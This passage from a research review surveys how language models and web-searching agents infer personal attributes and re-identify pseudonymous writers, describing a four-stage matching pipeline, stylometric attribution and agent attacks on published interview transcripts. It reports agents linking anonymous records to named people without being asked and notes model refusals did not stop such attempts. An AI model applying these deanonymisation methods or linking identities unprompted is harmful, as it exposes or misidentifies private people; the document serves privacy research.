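A model might answer correctly because it memorised the comments during training, along with other facts about their author, rather than because it inferred the answer from the text. Staab and colleagues tested for this by giving models the beginning of 720 comments and comparing their continuations with the originals. The close matches were text that appears all over the internet, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. The test could not be run on Anthropic's Claude models, but the results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the other models' correct answers. Memorisation is harder to rule out for newer models tested on SynthPAI, which has been public since 2024.

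A model can also infer an attribute correctly by guessing the most common value. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) raises this problem for attacks on models trained on personal records. Imputation means filling in a missing value from what is typical of similar people, and it can succeed without any information leaking from the individual's own record. For inference from text, the test is whether the writing makes an attribute more or less likely than it would be without the text.

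About one UK resident in twelve lives in Scotland, so the odds that a random British writer lives there are 1 to 11. Suppose people in Scotland are 100 times as likely as other Britons to call their shopping "the messages". A writer's use of the phrase raises the odds to 100 to 11, or about 90 per cent. Now suppose 60 per cent of adults and 40 per cent of teenagers would write a certain formal sentence. That sentence multiplies the odds that the writer is an adult by only 1.5, so a model that answers "adult" is relying mostly on how many adults there are.

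Single posts often contain little more than that. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used posts by 1,000 X users who had reported their own characteristics in a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed race correctly from one post 79 per cent of the time, the same accuracy as answering "White" every time. It guessed correctly for 96 per cent of White authors, 17 per cent of Black authors, 22 per cent of Hispanic authors and at most 3 per cent of Asian, mixed-race and other authors. Compared with always giving the most common answer, Claude did somewhat better on sex (69 against 54 per cent) and slightly better on political ideology, but no better on the other six attributes.

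With more material, a model can do better than guessing from population averages. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) used the adverts people had seen instead of their writing, and compared a model's guesses with Australian census data. Google's Gemini chose the right age bracket for 41 per cent of people, while always choosing the most common bracket would have been right for 21 per cent. Khan and colleagues have better evidence for text. They gave a model only the few posts their system had cited for an inference, typically about 3 per cent of a user's history. The model recovered the attribute 52 per cent of the time, against 7.5 per cent with the same number of random posts by the same user. If the model had relied only on population averages, the choice of posts would have made little difference.

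Stereotypes also cause errors, even in newer models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously. DeepSeek V4 attributed that answer to an adult in 90 per cent of trials, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 8 per cent. But when Claude had to estimate the age without a list to choose from, it was right in 26 per cent of trials, with an estimate usually counted as right if it was within three years. Lee chose the three texts because they did not fit stereotypes, so the results show how such errors arise but not how common they are.

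Models can make these assumptions even when the text gives no sign of who wrote it. *DAIQ* (2025) found that models given only a person's question tended to describe the asker as White, urban and highly educated. Models are therefore more likely to wrongly profile people outside those groups, and people whose writing doesn't match what others expect for their age.

A model's stated confidence does not reliably show which of its inferences are wrong. For five of Lee's six models, answers given with higher confidence were not more likely to be correct. By contrast, in Du and colleagues' study of AutoProfiler, two researchers accepted every sampled inference that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. But they had no confirmed facts about the Reddit users, so they could only judge whether the inferences were reasonable readings of the posts.

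### From several attributes to one person

Several correctly inferred attributes can still match many people. If 1,500 people in Glasgow are aged 27 to 29 and have a child about to start school, the invented paragraph alone doesn't identify anyone. Adding an occupation shared by one in 100 of them would leave about 15 people, and adding a university and a degree subject could easily leave only one.

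Filtering a pool of candidates by inferred attributes only works if the inferences are right, because one wrong attribute removes the true author. If each of four attributes is 85 per cent likely to be correct, and the errors are independent, all four are correct only 52 per cent of the time. An attacker can reduce this risk by searching on some of the attributes and using the rest to check the result.

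Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn, where people list their careers under their real names, for the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifiable. Filtering by inferred attributes left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and sex narrowed the search to a single profile. That profile also matched the user's inferred age and languages, which they had not used in the search.

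## Matching a pseudonymous profile to a known person

Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn by hand for ten Reddit users. To do the same for thousands of people, an attacker needs a method that compares whole profiles automatically and still works when a detail is wrong.

Researchers can test matching methods on a closed-world task. The attacker has one profile (the query) and a fixed pool of candidate profiles, and must either pick the candidate that belongs to the same person as the query or abstain. The query might be a pseudonymous account and the pool a set of named professional profiles, or the query might be a named profile and the pool a set of pseudonymous accounts. In both cases, a correct match links everything the account has posted to a named person. The task gets harder as the pool grows, and harder still if some queries have no match in it.

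### The four stages

The most detailed evidence on this task comes from Lermen and colleagues, whose method has four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. It follows the same order as Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings, but works on ordinary prose instead of a table.

The extract stage begins with everything a person has posted, which may be hundreds of comments. A language model discards those that reveal nothing about the writer and condenses the rest into a short profile of stated and inferred facts. The profile of the runner in the previous section might be "works in Glasgow, late twenties, child starting school in 2025, runs, has a bad knee".

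The search stage reduces the pool to a shortlist. Software converts each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words, so "starts P1 in August" should end up close to "has a child beginning primary school". The software compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by treating them as arrows and calculating the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle grows. The 15 or 100 candidates with the highest scores form the shortlist. This is fast because the software computes each embedding only once. Having a language model read every pair would be far too slow, since the largest of the experiments below had about 96 million pairs.

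In the reason stage, a language model reads the query and the shortlisted profiles, then picks the most likely match. In two of the three experiments, a more capable model then checked the chosen pair.

The calibrate stage gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the attacker names only the people whose matches score above a threshold. Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall. The simplest way to get a score is to have the model that checks each match state its confidence as a number. Lermen and colleagues also tried a tournament, in which a model compares two proposed matches at a time and picks the more convincing one. After 15 rounds, each match has a rating based on its wins and losses. A tournament needs a large batch of queries, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants to identify one particular person.

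The last two stages are necessary because embeddings find similar people, and the most similar candidate is not always the right person. Two Glasgow runners in their late twenties would have similar embeddings even if one had a child about to start school and the other had no children. A human reader would conclude from that difference that they were not the same person, but it affects only a small part of what the embedding represents. In one experiment, the most similar of 10,000 candidates was the right person for only about 60 per cent of queries, while the top 15 included the right person for about 80 per cent.

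The similarity score was a poor guide to which matches to trust. Lermen and colleagues mixed 5,000 queries that had a match with 5,000 that had none, and ranked them by each query's highest similarity score. The ranking separated the two groups barely better than chance.

### Three experiments

To check matches, researchers need people whose accounts they can already link. Lermen and colleagues found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from their biographies on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A language model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The task was then to find each LinkedIn user's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users.

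At 99 per cent precision, the method found 45.1 per cent of the accounts, or about 445 people, with four or five wrong matches. The researchers also adapted the Netflix method to this task. They compared users on 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and gave more weight to rare ones. At the same precision, the adapted method found 0.1 per cent of the accounts, or one person.

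The 45.1 per cent figure is uncertain because a handful of wrong answers determines where the threshold for 99 per cent precision falls. In a separate analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33 per cent at the same precision with the full pool. Both figures are far above the Netflix method's, but that method was designed for film ratings and was applied here to a fixed list of career details.

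The next experiment used films, which made the comparison fairer to the Netflix method. It covered 9,781 people who had posted in 2024 both in Reddit's largest general film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as a community for horror films. The task was to match each person's posts in the large community to their posts in the smaller ones. A language model turned the posts into lists of films with dates and estimated ratings, and both methods used these lists. At 99 per cent precision, the language-model method matched 2.8 per cent of people and the Netflix method matched none. At 90 per cent precision, the language-model method matched 8.5 per cent.

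These low figures are averages over people who had revealed very different amounts of information. Nearly half had mentioned only one film in both places, and at 90 per cent precision the method matched 3.1 per cent of them. It matched 23.2 per cent of those with five to nine films in common and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more, though that last group had only 241 people. Eight ratings had been enough to single out almost anyone in the Netflix data, but those were exact scores with dates, while on Reddit the model had to guess most ratings from the tone of a comment.

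For the third experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, with at least 100 comments in each. The split imitates someone who abandons an account and later opens a new one. The earlier parts were the queries, and the pool contained the 5,000 later parts plus 5,000 from other users as decoys. The full method, including the tournament, matched 67.3 per cent of users at 90 per cent precision (68 in the paper's abstract) and 38.4 per cent at 99 per cent precision. The Netflix method, which here compared the communities people had posted in, matched less than half a per cent.

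These conditions favour the attacker. Every query had a match in the pool. People who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to match than people who hide the connection, and two parts of one account are more alike than two accounts that someone keeps separate on purpose.

### What each stage adds

The table gives recall in per cent for the two experiments that Lermen and colleagues broke down by stage.

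| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit split in time, 90% precision | Reddit split in time, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Extract and search | 26.3 | 4.4 | 38.3 | 16.0 |
| With reasoning | 54.2 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 20.3 |
| With reasoning and tournament | not tested | not tested | 67.3 | 38.4 |

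Extraction and search alone far outperform the Netflix method, mainly because a summary can include any fact a person mentions, while the Netflix method needs a predefined list of attributes. But at 99 per cent precision, search alone found only 4.4 per cent of the Hacker News accounts, and adding reasoning raised this share tenfold. Part of that improvement came from better-calibrated confidence scores, which the reasoning model also supplied in that experiment.

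The Reddit experiment measured the two stages separately. At 99 per cent precision, choosing from the shortlist added about 4 percentage points to recall, and the tournament added another 18. An attacker who wants few mistakes therefore gains more from judging which matches are reliable than from finding more matches.

With the film data, however, the tournament cut recall at 90 per cent precision from 8.7 to 3.6 per cent. Lermen and colleagues point out that a small model judged the tournament, while a much stronger one had produced the confidence scores that the tournament replaced.

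Reasoning effort, meaning how much intermediate working a model does before it answers, also affected recall. In the LinkedIn experiment, high effort raised recall from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent at 99 per cent precision, but made no real difference at 90 per cent. The extra working seems to have helped mostly with telling very good matches from plausible ones. In the film experiment, where the evidence was thinner, high effort raised recall at both levels, from 5.2 to 8.5 per cent at 90 per cent precision and from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent at 99 per cent.

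### How success falls as the pool grows

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the query. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. Search alone fell faster, from 47.6 to 26.6 per cent. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the pool size *N*:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*

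Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore costs about 9 percentage points with reasoning. For search alone, the cost is about 14 points.

Nobody has tested the method on a million candidates. Extrapolating from smaller pools gives about 45 per cent recall at that size and 27 per cent at 100 million, both at 90 per cent precision. A similar extrapolation for the Reddit histories, from pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, gives about 35 per cent at one million. Lermen and colleagues call the Reddit extrapolation coarse. It uses only three pool sizes to estimate recall for a pool 100 times larger than the largest tested, and recall could fall faster once a pool contains many near-identical profiles.

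The measured results are more useful than the extrapolated ones for judging whether a particular data holder could identify a writer. Someone who knows the writer's employer, or an association the writer belongs to, starts with a pool of hundreds or thousands of candidates, and the method works best on pools of that size.

### Matching by writing style

Lermen and colleagues' method relies mainly on what people say, while stylometry measures how they say it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes some of the usual measures: average word and sentence length, the number of punctuation marks and of common words such as "the" and "is", and the share of words that occur only once. Writers can avoid mentioning an employer or a home town, but few are aware of habits such as how often they use semicolons.

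People studied wording to investigate authorship long before computers. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Lorenzo Valla used the wording of the Donation of Constantine, a supposed imperial grant to the pope, to prove it a forgery in 1440. Similar analysis later helped to establish who wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers* and to identify the Unabomber.

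Researchers can use language models to measure style without choosing the features in advance. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models, each on the books of a different author. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The test also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

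The main difficulty in matching texts by style is that people tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly. If two posts both discuss marathon training in Glasgow, a program may match them by subject instead of style. Subject matches are good enough for someone who only wants a name, and Lermen and colleagues use them. Relying on subject is a serious problem when the known writing and the anonymous text share no subjects, for example if an attacker has a person's work reports and wants to find their posts about an illness.

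Agarwal and colleagues tested that harder case, using queries that differed from the matching texts in both subject and genre. In one example, one person had written both instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news article about earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The pool contained tens of thousands of authors, including people who had written about homemade rugs or other news. An ordinary embedding, which captures meaning, ranked a text by the right author in the top eight for 0.2 per cent of the longer queries.

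The researchers then trained a language model on pairs of texts by the same author on very different subjects, so that it could not rely on subject matter. This model put the right author in the top eight for 42.1 per cent of the longer queries and in the top 100 for 84.9 per cent. As in the four-stage method, the search produced a good shortlist but was less reliable at ranking the top candidates. Another model, which compared the query directly with each of the top 100, raised the top-eight figure to 48.3 per cent. With shorter texts, typically about 200 words, that figure reached 68.4 per cent. These results are high for style alone, but a shortlist of eight does not identify the author.

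Other results also show that style is weaker evidence than content. The best scores on *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual test with 21,002 queries and 21,808 candidates, were far from perfect. The models that were best at ranking candidates were not the best at deciding whether two texts had the same author. An attacker needs the first ability to make a shortlist and the second to know when to abstain.

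Zhang and Zhang gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, news articles and asked which ones a particular journalist had written. Comparing the texts directly, it scored 0.50 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Adding style measurements and ten sample articles raised the score to 0.645. Half of the articles were by the journalist, so attributing every article to the journalist would have scored 0.667 on the usual definition of that measure.

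### Recognising an author from a few details

Academic papers and peer reviews are good test material because journals and conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers, reviewers' names from authors, or both. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether models could pick a paper's author from a list of the real author and four other experts in the field, given only the title and abstract. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, picked the right author 42 per cent of the time. Twenty graduate researchers who tried the same task on five papers each were right 11 per cent of the time.

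Random guessing among five people is right 20 per cent of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the researchers did worse than chance. The paper overstates this result by describing it as nearly a fourfold improvement over humans. The clues came mostly from content. The true author was much more often among the model's top guesses when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields.

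Newer models were trained on so much signed writing that they can sometimes name an author without a list of candidates. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished column, and the model named her as the most likely author. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, Piper writes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Piper notes that a lot of her writing is public.

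In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples. Their largest set consisted of 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 people for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Only the co-author who had helped to run the conference handled the reviews.

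Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49 per cent, and the openly available DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5 per cent. Fable also gave the correct username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17 per cent for Opus. This suggests that a model could link an unsigned comment posted elsewhere to the writer's Reddit account, although a username is not a real name.

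These figures are averages over all texts, so they understate how accurate an attacker could be by ignoring low-confidence answers. On the publicly available texts, Fable was right 27 per cent of the time. But it stated a confidence of 25 per cent or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were correct. An attacker who accepted only those answers would still correctly identify who wrote about 22 per cent of the texts.

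The models used both style and content, and Desai and colleagues could only partly separate the two. Among 1,559 public reviews, Fable named 80 per cent of reviewers who had cited their own work and 17 per cent of those who had not. Opus 5.5 could name a co-author for 12 per cent of 34 recent papers on language technology from five keywords, 53 per cent from the title and abstract, and 76 per cent from the full text. Knowing who works on a problem therefore explains much of the success with papers. The gain from the full text could come from style, more detailed content or both.

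Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing a model was likely to have seen. Fable identified 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the previous year, but only 2 per cent of those by users with none. The researchers also asked models to rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable named the reviewer for 76 per cent of conference reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people it rated 0.

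More reasoning effort mainly exposed people who were only a little familiar to the model. For 19 Reddit accounts that Fable rated this way, moving from the lowest to the highest effort raised its accuracy by about 36 percentage points. The extra effort made almost no difference for very familiar accounts, because Fable already recognised about nine in ten of their comments.

A candidate pool helps even a model that can name people from memory. Desai and colleagues repeated the test on 2,000 of the conference reviews and gave Fable the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. Its accuracy rose from 55 to 76 per cent. The highest possible score was 84 per cent because some reviewers had opted out of the list. When the true reviewer was listed, Fable was right about nine times out of ten.

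## Language-model agents that identify people by searching the web

Fable was more accurate when it had a list of reviewers, but someone who holds anonymous interviews or survey answers usually has no list of possible participants. Researchers call a task without such a list an open-world task. The agent has to find the person on the web as well as recognise them, and it should abstain if the person has left no public trace.

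Much like a human investigator, an agent picks out clues in the text, searches for pages that fit several of them, and compares the people it finds with the rest of the text. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave an agent 40 of the search histories that AOL had published in 2006. They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and left out any that directly identified the user, for example through searches for the user's own name. The agent named ten of the users, and the researchers found public evidence to support each name. In one case the agent started from a specialised profession, some local institutions and a few venues, none of which identified the user alone, and found only one person in the public records who fitted them all.

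### Discovery, confirmation and recall

An agent can arrive at the right name through discovery, confirmation or recall. Suppose an anonymous interviewee mentions directing a documentary about lighthouse keepers. In discovery, the agent searches for such films and finds the director's name on a festival's website. In confirmation, the model first guesses a particular director, then searches for that name to check. In recall, the model names the director from its training alone, as in the tests of peer reviews and Reddit comments in the previous section.

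The difference affects which protections could work. Taking down the festival's page would make the director harder to find by searching, but a model that has already learned who made the film could still name them. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting text from the web does not remove it from existing models.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI. Software called Anthropic Interviewer had interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had removed some details, including names and the titles of publications. But the software had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output, and published research lists its authors by name.

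The first attack appeared in January 2026. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 scientists had mentioned published work. Li then had an agent look for the publications, and it found the right ones for six of the 24. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

Finding the publication does not always identify the speaker, because a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Some of the six cases involved a thesis, which has a single author. Li rejected a seventh match, although the agent had rated its confidence "very high", because the scientist's main project still seemed to be under review. The agent had found earlier papers by much the same group. That transcript may become identifiable once the new paper is published.

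The scientists had reason to want anonymity. Some doubted their own technical skills or criticised their colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break the rules of an institution or a journal. Li told Anthropic about the attack the day after the release, and suggested withdrawing the dataset and asking participants to consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January it had clarified the dataset's description but taken no further action. Participants may have understood the arrangement differently, since the interviewer had told the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

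Lermen and colleagues then ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed names for 11 of them, and the researchers compared each transcript with the named person's public profile. They judged nine names correct and found that the other two profiles contradicted the transcripts, which gives an estimated precision of 82 per cent. Ko and colleagues, using a different agent, counted six identifications among the scientists. They could not tell whether these were the same six people Li had found, because neither study disclosed any identities.

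In October 2026 Wen and Li extended the attack to all 1,250 transcripts. Their first pass gave a high-confidence answer for 124, of which 61 named a person, 60 pointed to the Anthropic dataset itself and three pointed to a business. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times for each of those 61 transcripts and for 11 more that produced a name on a second attempt. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. This left 43 matches (3.4 per cent of the transcripts), including one that they found by another method. Scientists were easier to identify than the other groups, and only three of the matches were people in creative jobs.

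Models refused some requests to identify people, but refusals did not prevent these attempts.

### Why none of these rates is certain

Much of the gap between 25 per cent in Li's study and 3.4 per cent in Wen and Li's comes from their different denominators. Li's six matches are 25 per cent of the scientists who mentioned published work, but about 5 per cent of all 125. Lermen and colleagues found nine, which is 27 per cent of the 33 they tried and 7 per cent of the 125. Wen and Li's figure covers everyone in the dataset, and most of those people do not publish research.

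A harder problem is that the researchers had no list of the participants' names. They accepted a match when the public evidence fitted the transcript closely, but a close fit can still identify the wrong member of a research team. Lermen and colleagues write that the exact accuracy of both their experiment and Li's "cannot be fully verified".

Wen and Li's repeated runs show that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Desai and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this happens. They ran Claude Fable 5.2 five times on the same set of Reddit comments, without web access. It gave the same username every time for 33 per cent of the comments, and that username was right for 25 per cent of the comments, so about a quarter of its stable answers were wrong. Wen and Li's matches are probably more reliable, because their agent could check its answers on the web and they required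 high confidence. But it is unknown how many of the 43 matches are mistakes, or how many identifiable people the agent missed.

The count also depends on what qualifies as identifying someone. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), a paper from the same research group, reports 53 re-identifiable transcripts in the same dataset. That figure includes cases in which the evidence pointed to a small set of people, such as one paper's co-authors.

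Ko and colleagues could check one identification directly, because it came from their own group's ChatGPT logs, which had at most 12 users. They masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 conversations and gave them all to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining clues about an institution, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of events in that person's career. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group of people.

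### Tests with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues used 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. As in their matching experiment, a language model summarised the posts and removed direct identifiers but left in details such as employers and interests. An agent then searched the web for the person described.

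The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67 per cent, named the wrong person 25 times and abstained on 86, which gives a precision of 90 per cent. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, the agent identified between 25 and 52 per cent, with a precision of 72 to 90 per cent.

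Lermen and colleagues warn that these openly linked profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The experiment also can't show how much of the success came from the language model rather than the search engine.

Wen and Li designed AgentDoxx partly to separate the two. It consists of 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as web search on or off. The five best configurations included the right person among the names they offered for 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of the interviews. Two of these used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

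Without web search, those two models and a third open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the interviewees from memory. When search was on, Wen and Li separated confirmation from discovery by checking whether a model searched for the right name before that name appeared in its results. Kimi K3 did so in 22 per cent of the interviews and discovered the name through search in 19 per cent. For the Gemini models, and for GPT-5.6 Terra when it reasoned at length, discovery was three to five times as common as confirmation.

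Timing alone is indirect evidence, because a model can have a candidate name long before it searches for that name. Wen and Li therefore reran the interviews whose subjects Kimi K3 had identified correctly, this time with search turned off. It still named the right person in 81 per cent of the confirmation cases but only 25 per cent of the discovery cases. The two categories therefore seem to reflect a real difference in the information the model had before searching.

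Most failures happened because the search never found the right person. When a search result included the interviewee's name, the models identified them 91 per cent of the time, but even in the best configuration the name appeared in the results for only 53 per cent of interviews. Searching for longer did not reliably help. The five best configurations took between 41 and 258 seconds per interview on average, yet their accuracy differed by little more than one percentage point.

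An attacker can also ignore the names a model is less confident about. The models could offer several names for one interview, and in the six strongest configurations with search, only 18 to 45 per cent of all the names were right. Among the names the models marked as high or very high confidence, 89 to 97 per cent were right. Kimi K3 offered such a name for about 39 per cent of interviews with search and 12 per cent without it. These names were almost equally reliable with and without search, so search mainly increased the number of people Kimi K3 could identify with confidence.

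Accuracy on AgentDoxx is far above the 3.4 per cent from the real interviews, largely because every AgentDoxx interview drew on the interviewee's public web page. The benchmark therefore measures the risk to people with a public profile, and that risk varied widely by occupation. Averaged across configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of professors but 6 per cent of actors. A professor's employer, research area and publications together usually fit one person, while many actors are credited in the same film.

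These results may understate what agents can do, because none of the 15 configurations used Claude Fable 5.2 or the other models that did best in Desai and colleagues' tests of recall.

### Identification that nobody asked for

An agent may not need the web if its user already has a second dataset. Ko and colleagues showed this with the Netflix ratings, using pools of 1,000 subscribers and no web access. They gave GPT-5 two of a subscriber's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and general instructions on what to compare. It identified the right subscriber 79 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method, which a specialist has to tune by hand. Claude 4.5 was right 53 per cent of the time with two ratings, but both models exceeded 90 per cent with four.

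Another experiment tested whether agents link records when the user has not asked them to. Each test used two invented tables of ten people, one anonymous and one with identities, with exactly one person in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 46 of 60 tests, OpenAI's o4-mini in 24 and GPT-5 in 8. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5 found the person in 51.

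The set-up made agents more likely to link records without being asked than they would be in most office work. Ko and colleagues wrote questions that could only be answered using both tables, and a single overlap is easy to find among ten rows. The tests therefore show that agents can identify people as a by-product of other work, but do not measure how often this happens. A consultant who asks an agent to look for patterns in anonymous comments and a client list could learn who wrote one of the comments without wanting to.

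### When the agent names the wrong person

Agents often name the wrong person when they could have abstained. In some AgentDoxx interviews, the right person appeared in the search results but the model failed to identify them. Wen and Li report that the model named somebody else in 82 per cent of these cases.

The accuracy of high-confidence names varied with the person's occupation, the model and its access to search. Across all configurations, 90 per cent of the high-confidence names for professors were right, but only 48 per cent of those for actors. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash lost access to search, the share of its very-high-confidence names that were right fell from 99 to 55 per cent. In Desai and colleagues' tests without search, Claude Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with a stated confidence of at least 80 per cent in only 0.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 5.1 per cent for DeepSeek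 V4.1 Flash.

Precision also depends on how many of the people in a dataset can be found at all. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula:

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of people who can be found. Of those people, the attack names a share *T* correctly and a share *M* wrongly. Of the people who can't be found, it gives a name for a share *F*. Suppose 50 of 1,000 interviewees can be found, and an agent correctly names 30 of them and gives no name for the other 20. If it also names someone for 3 per cent of the 950 who can't be found, it adds about 29 wrong names. Its precision is then only 51 per cent, even though it rarely gives a wrong name. This effect could not appear in the Hacker News test, because everyone in it had a LinkedIn profile.

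An attacker can respond by accepting only the strongest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method for matching Reddit histories would still have about 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. At that precision, the method could wrongly name someone for at most about one in a million people without a match, but the researchers tested it on only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low an error rate.

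Being wrongly named can harm a person as seriously as being correctly identified. In *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect*, Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel (2026) describe an engineering student at the University of Pennsylvania whom online sleuths mistook for one of the men accused in a lawsuit over an alleged gang rape at Cornell University. He had never attended Cornell, but he had the same first and last name as the accused man. Strangers found his mobile number and sent him abuse, threatened his friends and family, and showed his face in angry videos. The case is not known to have involved AI, but an agent that searches for a name can confuse two people in the same way.

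A scientist wrongly named as the speaker in an anonymous interview would find it harder to clear their name than the student, who could at least point out that he had never been to Cornell. The scientist might have to answer for criticism of colleagues that they never made. The real speaker would be best placed to correct the mistake, but would have to give up their own anonymity to do so.

Researchers carried out all the agent attacks described here, and clear evidence of anyone using agents this way outside research is hard to find. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because people exposed by an agent would usually not know how someone had found them.

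## How re-identification is measured

To score a re-identification attack, researchers have to know who the people in the data are. If those people are truly anonymous, there is no list of right answers (the ground truth) to check the attacker's guesses against. Researchers have four main ways around this, each of which introduces its own bias. They remove the identifiers from public profiles, split one person's history in two, write synthetic texts about real people, or check guesses about anonymous texts by hand.

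### Where the right answers come from

When preparing the publicly linked Hacker News accounts, Lermen and colleagues deleted any detail that would lead a search straight to the owner, such as a personal website. They kept details that would lead elsewhere or to too many people, such as a university, a colleague's name or a local café. A stricter rule would have made the test harder. The account owners were also unusual, because they had chosen to be identifiable and had little reason to watch what they wrote.

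Lermen and colleagues argue that this bias inflates recall but not the rate of wrong names, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more freely about ordinary users. Wen and Li's results by occupation give this argument some support. Models confidently and correctly named far more professors than actors, but gave about six wrong high-confidence names per 100 interviews in both groups. Precision was lower for actors mainly because the models correctly named so few of them.

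Splitting one person's history lets researchers know the correct match for thousands of people, but it makes the two profiles unusually alike and favours people who write a lot. For the Reddit histories split in time, Lermen and colleagues kept only users with at least 200 comments over at least three years. In the film experiment, they dropped anyone who had not mentioned a film in both profiles, because no method limited to film opinions could have matched them. They therefore calculated recall only over people who had left something to match.

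AgentDoxx is Wen and Li's set of 822 synthetic interviews, which are invented conversations based on real people. Wen and Li started with a Reddit forum where people say who they are and invite questions, and kept the people who had linked to a working web page with usable details about themselves. A language model listed each person's attributes from these pages. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview for each person about using AI at work, with instructions to hint at direct identifiers without stating them. The eight interview questions came from an analysis of ten of the real Anthropic transcripts.

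Two other models checked the interviews for wrong occupations, exposed identifiers and contradictions, and people reviewed every interview that either model flagged. The reviewers removed a company's name if the speaker had founded the company, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. The final interviews included 31 per cent of the listed attributes explicitly and 22 per cent implicitly, and omitted the rest.

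To test whether the synthetic interviews were realistic, Wen and Li mixed 50 of them with 50 real ones and asked 30 people to judge ten each. The readers were right 49.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They judged interviews to be real in 105 of 150 cases when the interview was synthetic and 103 of 150 when it was real.

This is good evidence that the synthetic interviews read like real ones, but not that they reveal the same amount about the speaker. Wen and Li built every interview from web pages that an agent could find, while a real interviewee may mention nothing that anyone has published. Wen and Li also warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population. Journalists, film-makers, company founders or chief executives, professors and actors make up 57 per cent of the set.

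### How often a convincing match is wrong

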